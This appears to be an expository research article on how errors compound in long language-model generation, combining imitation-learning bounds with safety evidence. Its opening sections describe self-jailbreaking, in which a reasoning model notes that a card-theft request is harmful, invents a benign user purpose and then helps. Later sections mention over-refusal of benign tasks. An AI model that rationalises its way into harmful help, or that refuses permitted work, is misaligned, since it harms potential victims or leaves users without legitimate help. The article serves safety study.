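# How small deviations compound into unsafe completions during long generation by language models

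## Text generation as a sequence of decisions

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next. An early error can therefore affect everything after it. The concern in AI safety is that a model may start out handling a harmful request properly, make a small concession, and then continue in a way that is consistent with that concession. The theory of how such errors compound comes mostly from imitation learning, in which a program learns a task by copying an expert. The evidence comes from long responses, long conversations and tasks that models carry out with software tools.

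In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) asked s1.1-7B, a small open model with extra training on science and puzzle problems, for a plan to steal customers' card details from a shop. The model first wrote that the request was problematic, then that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences. Nothing in the request suggested this, and nobody had tried to trick the model. But once the model had written this explanation, helping was consistent with it, and the model went on to describe techniques in detail.

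The pattern is common, at least in open models that developers have trained to reason about maths or code without matching safety training. Such models gave unsafe answers to 60% to 95% of 313 harmful requests, compared with under 5% for the models they started from. Between 20% and 60% of the unsafe answers followed at least one such self-persuading sentence, and in more than 85% of those cases the model had also correctly written that the request was harmful. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a broader count, which included every case where a model identified the risk and answered anyway. These cases made up 93.7% of the unsafe responses from DeepSeek-R1. In more than half of the paper's cases, though, the model simply adds a warning and then answers. In 37% to 41%, depending on the model, it reinterprets the user's purpose, as in the card case.

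The concession itself only partly explains the unsafe completion. Yong and Bach also measured activity inside s1.1-7B and found a strong lean towards compliance at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. In a trace they followed line by line, the rationalising sentences weakened the internal signal for harm and strengthened the one for compliance. When the researchers raised the harm signal again just after such a sentence, refusals returned.

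### The model as a policy

The pieces of text are tokens: words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Autoregressive generation means producing them one at a time, each conditioned on the prompt and all earlier tokens. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ of $T$ tokens, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, write the probability of the whole response as a product:

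$$P_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\,\cdot\,\pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\,\cdots\,\pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

Each factor is the probability $\pi_\theta$ that the model gives to one token. Here $\theta$ stands for the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and $y_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before position $t$.

Reinforcement learning, the study of learning by trial and reward, has long dealt with sequential decisions, and its terms also apply to text generation. The state is everything the model conditions on at a step, here the pair $(x, y_{<t})$. The action is the next token. The model is a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in a given state, and the full sequence of states and actions is a trajectory. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) compares this process to a writer who looks at the page so far, chooses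 the next word and adds it to the page.

In plain text generation, the next state is just the old state plus the chosen token. Nothing else affects the result, whereas a robot may slip on a wet floor. Ordinary generation also cannot delete earlier tokens. A model can write that it has changed its mind, but the earlier concession stays in the state, and every later token is conditioned on both the concession and the retraction. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) adds that a special token ends the response, and only then does the response receive a score. Every earlier token scores zero, so a bad score for the card-theft answer would not by itself show that the trouble began with the imagined security professional.

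Nie (2026) points out in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* that the same token can be a different decision in a different state. For example, writing a paragraph on weak points in shop security is a different decision straight after a request to steal than after a line establishing that the reader tests defences for a living. Nie also stresses that the states a model visits depend on its own policy. Training that changes a few choices therefore changes which states come up later.

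A reasoning trace is a trajectory made up of the intermediate text that a reasoning model writes before its final answer. The earlier example of the security professional comes from one. An agent run is a trajectory in which the model also calls tools. The model writes a command, a program executes it, and the result is added to the state, so results from outside the model can also push the trajectory off course.

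### Whose text each kind of training uses

Developers train a model in stages, and who wrote the text at each stage matters here. The Olmo 3 models are a convenient example because the Allen Institute for AI has published their whole training process.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token of existing documents. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the same objective but applies it to prompts with example responses, as defined in *OLMo-Detect* (2026). Preference training shows the model two responses to a prompt and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, and a checking program or a second model scores them. The table follows Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning version, as described in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025).

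| Stage | What the model learns from | Who wrote the text |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The next token in documents, up to 5.9 trillion tokens | Authors of web pages, academic papers and other collected sources |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The next token in about 2.3 million example responses | Other models, chiefly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 |
| Preference training | Pairs of responses to 200,000 prompts | A strong model (Qwen3 32B) for the better response, a weak one (Qwen3 0.6B) for the worse |
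| Reinforcement learning | Scores for responses to about 100,000 prompts | The model itself |

Zhao and colleagues call training on-policy when the current model has just produced the text, and off-policy when the text comes from elsewhere. Preference training can be either, since some developers draw the response pairs from the model being trained. Standard reinforcement learning is more restricted because its update compares the model's new and old probabilities on attempts the model itself made. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, warns that using another model's attempts makes that comparison meaningless.

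Almost all of Olmo 3's dedicated safety examples are off-policy, meaning that other models wrote the text. For the smaller, 7-billion-parameter model, Ettinger and colleagues list about 90,000 safety prompts in supervised fine-tuning and about 12,000 in preference training. The reinforcement learning prompts cover mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with no safety category. The smaller model's score on standard safety tests still rose from 67.7 to 70.7 during reinforcement learning.

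Imitation-learning researchers have a name for training of the supervised kind: behaviour cloning. In the definition that Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, use, an expert policy performs the task, someone records its trajectories, and the learner fits a policy that predicts the expert's action in each recorded state. For a language model the quantity to minimise is

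$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\text{data}}} \log \pi_\theta(y^\star \mid s)$$

where $y^\star$ is the token the expert wrote in state $s$. The part to notice is $d_{\text{data}}$, which says that the states come from the data. Next-token training is a case of behaviour cloning, and the expert is whoever wrote the text.

### Exposure bias

After training, the model continues from states that its own output has created. Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, describes exposure bias as the mismatch that seems to arise when a model sees only true contexts in training and then has to continue from contexts it generated. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares this kind of training to learning chess by watching a grandmaster. The moves are excellent, but they occur in positions a novice rarely reaches, and the novice never learns what to do after a blunder. Similarly, a well-written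 example of a refusal contains no concession, so a model trained on it gets no practice in retracting one.

How much this matters in practice has been disputed for years. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the plainest recent evidence. It studies small models that were compressed to under three bits per weight and retrained to match the originals on fixed text. The compressed models kept 86% of the original performance on short questions that required no free writing. They kept 27% on a set of maths problems where the original writes about 410 tokens, and 16% on a set where it writes about 3,200. Many long answers collapsed into loops. Longer problems are also harder, so the decline alone is weak evidence that deviations compound. The results of further training on the compressed model's own text are stronger evidence. This training cut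 looping in one model from 70% of answers to 17%, and the same method improved reasoning far more than a matching amount of extra training on fixed text.

*Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) reports evidence that a language model can partly recover from a bad opening. The model continued 100-token openings that were real text, its own output, text with the words shuffled, or random. Even after the random openings, its continuations showed basic language structure, rather than the worsening nonsense expected if errors simply piled up.

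That recovery is of form, and the card-theft answer was already fluent. Recovering from errors in content looks harder. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 would give a wrong answer and then invent false claims to support it, although in a separate check they could identify 67% and 87% of those mistakes, respectively. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured the effect in Qwen3 models. A claim was more likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim than after a supported one, by a factor of 1.08 in the smallest model and 1.71 in one with 8 billion parameters. The effect held within responses that mixed supported and unsupported claims, which helps rule out topic difficulty as the explanation. The larger model did make fewer false claims to begin with. Both studies concern factual claims,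 so they give a reason to expect something similar with refusals but don't measure it.

### Refusals and unsafe completions

A refusal is a response that declines the request, whether the model says so directly or offers something else instead. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three sources of refusal: the model itself, a classifier that stops the request, and a filter that checks the finished output. On one set of harmless but alarming-looking prompts, a classifier blocked 17.4% of requests to Anthropic's Opus 5, and the model itself refused a further 6.2%. The distinction matters for compounding errors because a classifier that reads only the request has made no earlier concessions that could influence its decision.

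An unsafe completion is a response that gives harmful help. Researchers usually have another model grade responses for safety. Yong and Bach's grader scored only the final answer, from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (extremely unsafe), with the cut-off at 2. A response whose reasoning deviated and then recovered before the final answer would therefore count as safe.

A model can avoid an unsafe completion without refusing the request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a training method OpenAI used for GPT-5, which rewards the model for helping as much as the safety rules allow, including with partial answers that nobody could use to do harm. A falling refusal rate is therefore weak evidence of rising harm. Models can also fail in the opposite direction by refusing harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) applies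 the term to any refusal of a benign task, however sensitive the material, and such tasks may include translating a hateful sentence. A model that refused everything would never write an unsafe completion, so a safety result means little without the over-refusal rate.

### What "safety decays with length" can mean

The phrase combines three questions. The first is whether risk per step rises, so that a run with no failures so far is more likely to fail at step 300 than at step 3. The second is whether total risk rises merely because there are more steps. It does, even at a constant rate; for example, with a 1% chance of failure per step, only about 37 of 100 runs are still clean after 100 steps. The third is whether a model that has deviated returns to safe behaviour, which also determines whether harm can grow with the square of the length. As Serval (2026) warns in *Context Injection and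 Long-Horizon Reliability*, a falling curve of clean runs does not show whether the risk per step is constant or rising.

Serval's own experiment shows how much the answers can vary within a single run. Qwen3-8B processed a ledger of 400 records, and for each one it had to update a running count, add two numbers and flag any code that had already appeared.

The error rate for additions was nearly steady, between 0.37% and 0.49% per step. Longer runs contained more mistakes mainly because they contained more additions, although the data do not exclude a modest rise in the error rate. The error rate for spotting repeated codes rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. Part of that increase reflects harder items, since long gaps between repeats, such as 300 steps, can occur only later in a run, but false alarms on new codes also rose.

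The model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then altered the count once in each of 20 runs, and in all 20 the model went on counting from the wrong number. When a reminder of the true count preceded every later message, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps. Counting was the most reliable part of the task, yet the model did not recover from an error without reminders. A model's refusals could also be reliable until something disrupts them, or they could fail often and recover each time. Measuring the share of runs with no failure would make the second kind of model look worse, even if it did less harm.

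A step can be a token, a conversation turn or a tool call, and an error rate measured for one does not apply to the others. For example, dividing a 1% failure rate per turn by the number of tokens in a turn gives a meaningless figure, because the tokens are not separate chances to fail. A few tokens determine the direction of the response, and the rest follow from them. Single-turn and multi-turn results can also differ. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 handled single-turn harmful requests somewhat worse than recent Claude models, but did about as well as its predecessor, Mythos 5, over several turns.

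In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) therefore measure accuracy separately for the step, the turn (which may hold many steps) and the whole task. When they placed errors in a model's earlier turns of a long sum, its later turns became less accurate, but models that reasoned before answering were unaffected. In Yong and Bach's cases, however, the deviation happened within a single turn, between one sentence of the reasoning and the next, so this result does not show that reasoning protects against compounding in general.

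## How a small error rate can cause quadratically growing harm

A learner can match its expert closely in tests and still fail when it acts alone. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a program that learned to steer a car in a video game by copying a person's driving. It predicted the person's steering about as well on new recorded frames as on the frames it had trained on. But when it drove by itself, it failed three or four times a lap, and training on more recordings of the same kind never fixed this. A slight steering error took the car towards the edge of the road, where the person had rarely driven. The program had few examples to copy there, so it steered even worse.

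The test measured errors in states the expert visited, but the crashes happened in states the learner reached on its own. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that this mismatch can make the total loss grow with the square of the number of steps. Researchers who study text generation still start from that possibility, as Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do in *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning*.

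### Where the square comes from

Take a task of $T$ steps in which each step costs between 0 and 1. For safety, 0 could mean a harmless step and 1 a fully unsafe one. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected total cost when policy $\pi$ acts throughout, and $\pi^*$ for the expert. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the learner picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the states that the expert visits. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the earlier bound as

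$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

To see why, follow the learner up to its first error. Until then it has made the same choices as the expert, so it is still in the kind of state that the recordings cover, and the error rate from the recordings applies. If that rate is $\varepsilon_t$ at step $t$, the first error falls on step $t$ with probability at most $\varepsilon_t$. Now assume the worst about everything that follows. The learner pays the full cost of 1 at step $t$ and at every later step, where the expert would have paid nothing. That makes $T-t+1$ costly steps. Adding up over all the places where the first error could fall gives

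$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1)\;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t \;=\; T\cdot T\varepsilon$$

The final equality holds because the rates $\varepsilon_t$ have average $\varepsilon$ and therefore sum to $T\varepsilon$. One factor of $T$ comes from the number of steps at which the first error can occur, and the other from the number of steps that this error can spoil.

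If every step carries the same risk, the sum comes to about half of $T^2\varepsilon$, because the first error falls midway on average and spoils only the second half. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) does the calculation this way and caps the loss at $T$, since a run of $T$ steps cannot lose more than that. The bound is therefore uninformative once $\varepsilon$ exceeds $1/T$, which is one error in 2,000 tokens for a 2,000-token response.

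A language model's word choices differ from any particular writer's far more often than that, because most sentences can continue in several good ways. Rajaraman and colleagues prove a version of the result for an expert that chooses at random among several actions, where $\varepsilon$ measures the distance between the learner's probabilities and the expert's. For safety, it is more useful if $\varepsilon$ covers only the tokens that turn a safe response towards an unsafe one, so that a harmless synonym is not an error. The first-error argument still works if safe states replace the expert's states.

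### Examples that reach the bound

Without further assumptions, a more careful proof can't remove one factor of $T$, even though the argument assumed the worst throughout. The lecture slides *Imitation Learning & Behavioral Cloning* (Janson, 2024) give an example with only three states. From the start state, one action leads to a good state that gives a reward of 1 per step, and the other leads to a bad state that gives no reward. The expert always goes to the good state and earns a total reward of $T-1$.

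The learner takes the wrong action at the start with probability $T\varepsilon$. If it reaches the good state, it copies the expert perfectly. If it reaches the bad state, it stays there. On the expert's path, it errs only at the first of $T$ steps, so its average error rate is exactly $\varepsilon$. Its expected loss is $T\varepsilon$ times $T-1$, which is almost $T^2\varepsilon$. The learner's actions in the bad state don't affect $\varepsilon$, because the expert never goes there. The loss would be the same even if the bad state had an exit that the expert would have used at once.

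Examples of this kind assume a learner with error rate $\varepsilon$ and leave open whether any sensible training method would produce it. Rajaraman and colleagues note that behaviour cloning would solve Ross and Bagnell's original example perfectly after a single expert trajectory. But they also construct harder problems on which every learner loses an amount proportional to $|\mathcal{S}|T^2/N$, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of possible states and $N$ is the number of trajectories it learns from. This holds even for a learner that can ask the expert what to do during its own attempts. So a better algorithm would not remove the quadratic growth, at least on the hardest problems.

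An example by Matti Kääriäinen is closer to text generation. The task is to label a sequence with zeros and ones, and the learner predicts each label with the help of the one before. In training it sees the true previous label and errs with probability $\varepsilon$. At test time it has only its own previous prediction. Ross and colleagues give the expected number of wrong labels in a sequence of length $T$ as

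$$\frac{T}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon}+\frac{1}{2}$$

The formula follows from a simple process. Let $p_t$ be the probability that label $t$ is wrong. That happens if the previous label was right and the learner slips, or if the previous label was wrong and the learner faithfully builds on it:

$$p_t = (1-p_{t-1})\,\varepsilon + p_{t-1}\,(1-\varepsilon)$$

Starting from $p_0=0$, this gives $p_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1-(1-2\varepsilon)^t\right)$, and the sum of these probabilities is the formula above. With 100 labels and an error rate of 0.001, the expected number of wrong labels is about 4.7, compared with 0.1 if errors did not spread.

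For short sequences the total is close to $\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon T^2$. For long ones it levels off at $T/2$, which is no better than guessing each label at random. Daumé, Langford and Marcu (2009), in *Search-based Structured Prediction*, cite the result as proof that training on true previous labels can lead to almost arbitrarily bad performance. In a reply to the blog post *What is the right form of modularity in structured prediction?*, Kääriäinen attributes the levelling-off to errors cancelling each other out, since with only two labels a second error returns the sequence to the correct labels. Errors in unsafe text seem unlikely to cancel out much, because a further mistake in a harmful answer would rarely turn it into a refusal.

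### What one mistake costs if the expert takes over

The quadratic bound assumes that every step after the first error also goes wrong. This is often far too pessimistic. For example, a driver who drifts out of lane usually steers back within seconds. Ross and colleagues prove a second bound that accounts for such recovery, and the proof is short enough to give in full.

Suppose the learner takes one wrong action in some state and the expert then controls every later step. Compare the expected cost with what it would have been if the expert had acted from that state onwards. Let $u$ be the largest such difference, over all wrong actions and all the states that the learner reaches. Suppose also that the learner disagrees with the expert at a rate $\varepsilon$, this time averaged over the learner's own states. Then

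$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

For the proof, picture a series of runs in which the learner acts for the first $t$ steps and the expert does the rest. Call the expected cost of such a run $J_t$. With $t=0$ the expert does everything, so $J_0 = J(\pi^*)$. With $t=T$ the learner does everything, so $J_T=J(\pi)$. The total difference splits into single steps:

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*) = (J_1-J_0)+(J_2-J_1)+\cdots+(J_T-J_{T-1})$$

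Each bracket $J_t-J_{t-1}$ compares the costs of two runs. The learner controls the first $t-1$ steps in both, so both reach step $t$ with the same mix of states. At step $t$, the learner acts in one run and the expert in the other. From step $t+1$, the expert controls both. The two runs can differ in cost only if the learner and expert choose different actions at step $t$, and then by at most $u$. Each bracket is therefore at most $u$ times the learner's error rate at that step, and the $T$ brackets sum to at most $uT\varepsilon$.

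Rajaraman, Han and colleagues call this property recoverability in *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning*. A small $u$ means that a competent policy could recover from any single mistake with little added harm. If the policy needs only a few steps to get back to where it would have been, $u$ stays constant as the task gets longer, and the total harm grows linearly. If a mistake is permanent, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the second bound is no better than the first.

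In generated text, $u$ is never zero for a harmful token, because the user has read it even if the model retracts it at once. $u$ is probably small when the model has only written a sympathetic sentence about the user's motives. It is large when an agent has just deleted the only copy of a database, and later good behavior won't reduce it.

Recoverability is a property of the situation and the expert, so a model can fail to recover even from a state where recovery would be easy. Qwen3-8B did this in Serval's ledger experiment, where it needed reminders to get back to the true count. For the same reason, it matters that the second bound measures $\varepsilon$ in the learner's own states. In Janson's example, the learner's error rate is $\varepsilon$ on the expert's path but $T\varepsilon$ on its own path, since every step in the bad state is another mistake. Substituting $T\varepsilon$ for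 $\varepsilon$ makes the second bound quadratic in $T$ again, even if the bad state has an exit and $u$ equals 1.

Rajaraman, Han and colleagues compared training methods and confirmed that an expert's ability to recover from mistakes doesn't help a learner that has never seen the expert recover. They assume that any one mistake leads to a loss of at most $\mu$ (their symbol for $u$). A learner that can try the task and ask the expert about the states it reaches then loses at most about $\mu T|\mathcal{S}|/N$. A learner that only has recordings can still lose an amount proportional to $T^2|\mathcal{S}|/N$, however many recordings it studies. DAgger, a method that Ross and colleagues proposed together with their second bound, collects the expert's advice on the states the learner reaches.

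### A response of 2,000 tokens

Some made-up numbers show how much recovery matters. Suppose that a model handling harmful requests has a chance of 0.00001 per token, one in 100,000, of turning from a safe response towards an unsafe one. Its responses are 2,000 tokens long. The probability of at least one such deviation is

$$1-(1-0.00001)^{2000}\approx 0.02$$

or about 2%. If the model never recovers, a deviation at a random point leaves it off course for 1,000 tokens on average. The expected number of off-course tokens per response is 2% of 1,000, or about 20. If the model instead gets back to safe behaviour within ten tokens, the expected number is 2% of ten, or about 0.2. The model deviates equally often in both cases, but recovery cuts the unsafe text by a factor of 100.

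The gap also widens with length:

| Response length (tokens) | Chance of any deviation | Expected off-course tokens without recovery | Expected off-course tokens with recovery in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 5 | 0.1 |
| 2,000 | 2.0% | 20 | 0.2 |
| 4,000 | 3.9% | 79 | 0.4 |
| 8,000 | 7.7% | 312 | 0.8 |

When the length of a generation doubles, the chance of a deviation roughly doubles. The amount of unsafe text also roughly doubles if the model recovers from deviations, but roughly quadruples if it doesn't.

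The average of 20 unsafe tokens per response is somewhat misleading, because about 98 responses in 100 contain no unsafe text and the other two contain around 1,000 unsafe tokens each. A developer who read a few dozen responses might well see nothing wrong.

### Harm counted once and harm that accumulates

Whether 2% or 20 tokens is the right summary depends on what counts as harm. Suppose an unsafe completion counts once, however long it is. To produce one, the model must deviate at least once, and the probability of that is at most $T\varepsilon$, the sum of the error rates over all $T$ steps. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, the risk therefore grows at most linearly with length. This bound holds whether or not the model can recover, because the first error always happens in a state that was still safe. Recovery can only lower the risk, by correcting some deviations before the completion becomes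 unsafe.

Many safety tests, including Yong and Bach's, count harm in this way. The percentage of unsafe responses in such a test can't show the quadratic growth that Ross and Bagnell described, even if it is happening. The percentage could rise faster than linearly with length only if the error rate per step also rose, which would be refusal decay.

If every further unsafe token or action adds to the harm, the 20 tokens are the better measure, and without recovery the total harm can grow with the square of the length. This way of counting seems more natural for agents that act in the world. If an agent has started to send fraudulent emails, the hundredth email reaches another victim just as the first did. Counting this way suits written answers less well, because once a harmful plan is complete enough to use, a few more paragraphs of it probably add little harm.

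Many real cases will lie in between. Suppose an unsafe answer does all its damage in its first 100 tokens and then only repeats itself. A single deviation then causes at most 100 units of harm, however long the response, so the expected harm in the 2,000-token example is at most about 2% of 100, or 2. For responses much longer than 100 tokens, expected harm again grows linearly with length, even though the model never recovers. The growth rate depends on whether the harm from one deviation is capped, which can happen either because the model recovers or because further tokens add no harm. Bagnell similarly advises treating $T$ as an effective horizon, for instance the length of time over which one mistake can propagate, rather than the number of decisions.

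### Why the bound is a poor forecast

$T^2\varepsilon$ is an upper bound, and a model with a given error rate may fall far below it, depending on where the errors occur. In the 2,000-token example, the bound is 40 expected off-course tokens, twice the number for evenly spread errors. A model reaches this bound if its whole 2% risk of deviating falls on the first token, as with the learner in Janson's example. If the whole risk fell on the last token instead, the expected number would be 0.02. The average error rate and the chance of a deviation are the same in both cases, and neither model ever recovers, but the first produces 2,000 times as much unsafe text on average.

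The bound also leaves out how errors lead to further errors. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes one way this can happen. In recordings of human driving, a driver who is braking now was usually braking a moment ago, so a program can achieve a low error rate on the recordings just by repeating the last action. But when that program brakes by mistake on the road, it keeps braking because it was already braking. Something similar could plausibly happen with text, where a good prediction usually continues in the direction of the previous sentence, but the driving example alone does not establish that.

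The same researchers found that plain behaviour cloning did very well on the standard imitation-learning benchmarks, where the learner could represent the expert's policy and had plenty of data. By their analysis, the full quadratic growth in total error is unavoidable only when the learner cannot represent the expert's policy and the expert never visits some of the states the learner reaches. If the expert visits all of them at least occasionally, the upper bound on total error is lower.

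A low error rate on existing text therefore does not show which of these situations a language model is in. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, applied the imitation-learning analysis to language generation and found that errors accumulated and made the generated text worse. Perplexity, a standard score for how well a model predicts existing text, did not reflect this accumulation.

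## When training by imitation avoids quadratic growth

The best-known argument that long outputs must fail is simpler than the quadratic bound, and gloomier. It comes from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, an interview from March 2024, LeCun argued that every new token has some chance of taking the response outside the set of reasonable answers. If that chance is $e$, and errors at different tokens are independent, a response of $T$ tokens stays within the set with probability

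$$(1-e)^T$$

With an error rate of 1% per token, only about two in a billion 2,000-token responses would be free of errors. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that LeCun stood by this conclusion in a September 2025 talk, adding that autoregressive models "cannot be made factual, non-toxic, etc."

### What the exponential argument assumes

Miranda (2026) points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the algebra is correct. Whether trained models behave as the formula assumes is an open question.

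One assumption is that errors are independent, which LeCun called "a very strong assumption" in the interview. If errors cluster, more responses have none. Suppose a model gets 1% of its tokens wrong, but all the wrong tokens fall in one response out of every hundred. Then 99% of responses have no wrong tokens, however long they are. Chakrabarti's finding that unsupported claims tend to follow other unsupported claims suggests that errors cluster to some extent.

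Exponential decay doesn't require independence, only a constant hazard, which is the chance of a first failure at each step. How much the decay matters then depends on how large the hazard is. In the earlier example, a rate of one in 100,000 per token left 98% of responses without a deviation, and LeCun gives no reason why training could not push the rate that low.

The formula also gives every token equal weight. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) proposes separate error rates for a few key tokens, which hold the text together, and for all the others:

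$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

Here $k$ of the $n$ tokens are key tokens. If a 2,000-token response has 20 key tokens, each with a 1% chance of error, and every other token has a 1 in 100,000 chance, the response has about an 80% chance of being correct. The paper assumes that $k$ grows more slowly than $n$. That is plausible for an essay with one main argument, but less so for Serval's ledger, where every record added a new sum that could be wrong.

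Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026), in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, define the weight of a token more exactly for distillation, in which a small student model learns from a large teacher. A token's weight is how much the student's imitation error would increase if the teacher were forced to write that token at one point but generated every other token freely. This is close to recoverability, since a competent policy takes over right after the mistake. Changing a plus to a minus in a derivation has a large weight, while changing "excellent" to "great" has almost none.

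Their experiments suggest that the difference matters in training. Some students learned only from the teacher's full next-token probabilities, while others also learned from single tokens sampled from the teacher. The second group matched the teacher less well on the teacher's own text but did better on benchmarks, because their error rose less when they continued their own text.

The last assumption is that a response never recovers from an error, but in a maths solution a model can often correct a wrong step a few lines later.

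### Why length can drop out

Both LeCun's formula and the $T^2\varepsilon$ bound start from a given error rate. Foster and colleagues instead start from the training data, and ask how much less reward a learner earns than the expert after training on $N$ expert trajectories. This shortfall is the learner's regret.

The main idea is easiest to see with an expert that always takes the same action in the same state. Suppose the learner chooses from a finite set $\Pi$ of candidate policies, one of which is the expert's. Take some other candidate, and let $\rho$ be the probability that it disagrees with the expert at least once during a run. The chance that it agrees with the expert throughout all $N$ recorded runs is

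$$(1-\rho)^N \le e^{-\rho N}$$

A candidate with a large $\rho$ will therefore almost certainly contradict one of the recordings, and the learner can reject it. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every candidate that survives has

$$\rho \le \frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}$$

The bound does not depend on the number of steps, because one disagreement anywhere in a recording is enough to reject a candidate. With a million candidate policies and 1,700 recordings, there is a 95% chance that the chosen policy disagrees with the expert in at most 1% of runs, whether each run has 100 steps or 10,000.

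When the learner acts alone, it visits the same states the expert would have visited until the two first disagree. The probability of at least one disagreement is therefore $\rho$ whichever of them is acting, so distribution shift does not increase it. Only runs with a disagreement can lose reward, and each loses at most $R$, the largest possible total, so the regret is at most $R\rho$.

Ross and Bagnell also analyzed the learner up to its first error, but they bounded the chance of any error in a run by multiplying the average error rate per step by $T$. This bound overstates the chance if the errors fall in the same few runs. Foster and colleagues avoid the extra factor of $T$ by bounding the chance directly.

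Language models assign probabilities to many tokens, so a single mismatch can't rule a candidate out. Here the logarithmic loss helps, which is the quantity that next-token training minimises. Adding it up over a whole recording gives the negative logarithm of the recording's total probability, so minimising it means choosing the model that makes complete trajectories most likely. Foster and colleagues measure the remaining error by the squared Hellinger distance, which is 0 when two distributions over trajectories are identical and 2 when they don't overlap at all. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

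$$D_H^2(\hat\pi,\pi^*) \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the learned policy. Length is again absent. If the expert is deterministic, the regret is at most $4R$ times this distance.

### The conditions and the rates

This result requires that the set $\Pi$ contain the expert's policy and that $\log|\Pi|$, which measures how much there is to learn, not grow with the length $T$. The second condition is reasonable if the policy uses the same parameters at every step, as the transformers behind current language models do. If a policy has separate parameters for each step, there is $T$ times as much to learn.

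$R$ also matters. A fixed $R$ fits harm that counts once per response, and $R=T$ fits harm that can occur at every step. The table gives the rates from Foster and colleagues without constants and minor logarithmic factors. $\Pi_t$ is the set of choices for a single step.

| Expert and learner | Regret with total reward at most $R$ | Regret with reward up to 1 per step |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic expert, shared parameters | $R\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/N$ | $T\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/N$ |
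| Deterministic expert, separate parameters | $TR\log\lvert\Pi_t\rvert/N$ | $T^2\log\lvert\Pi_t\rvert/N$ |
| Random expert, shared parameters, worst case | $R\sqrt{\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/N}$ | $T\sqrt{\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/N}$ |
| Random expert, shared parameters, recoverable task | no separate rate | $\tilde\mu\sqrt{T\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/N}+T\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/N$ |

In the third row, the regret grows only in proportion to $T$ when the number of recordings $N$ is fixed, but keeping the regret below a fixed level requires $N$ to grow with $T^2$. A task twice as long then needs four times as many recordings, compared with twice as many for a deterministic expert.

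Random experts are harder to copy because the learner has to estimate frequencies. For example, distinguishing a 50% chance from a 51% chance takes on the order of 10,000 observations. Foster and colleagues prove that no learner can avoid the quadratic requirement in the worst case, even if it can question the expert during its own attempts. Their example has three states, two actions and two candidate policies.

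The last row shows that recovery also matters here. $\tilde\mu$ is a version of the recoverability measure $u$ that also counts actions better than the expert's. If $\tilde\mu$ stays constant as tasks get longer, the number of recordings needed grows only in proportion to $T$. Text generation belongs in the bottom two rows because people rarely write the same answer twice. The amount of data it needs for harms that add up depends on how much effect one choice can have.

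When parameters are shared and the learner can represent the expert, Foster and colleagues find no general advantage in letting the learner consult the expert about the learner's mistakes. They do construct a two-step task where consulting the expert helps enormously. The expert's first action follows a very complicated random rule, which takes many recordings to copy. A learner that can see how the expert responds to the learner's first action doesn't need the rule, because it can learn a simple correction for the second step. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that the example is contrived, but it shows that correcting a mistake can be much easier to learn than avoiding it.

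### Experiments in control, games and language

Foster and colleagues tested the theory on four tasks. In each, the learner had the same network architecture as the expert, so it could represent the expert's policy. They also scaled the rewards so that the expert's total stayed at 1 or below. The theory predicts that length won't matter under these conditions.

In a simulated walking task and the Atari game Beamrider, regret hardly changed as the length increased from 50 to 500 steps. In Beamrider it fell slightly, perhaps because longer recordings contain more examples to learn from. In a simple driving game with obstacles, regret rose a little with length.

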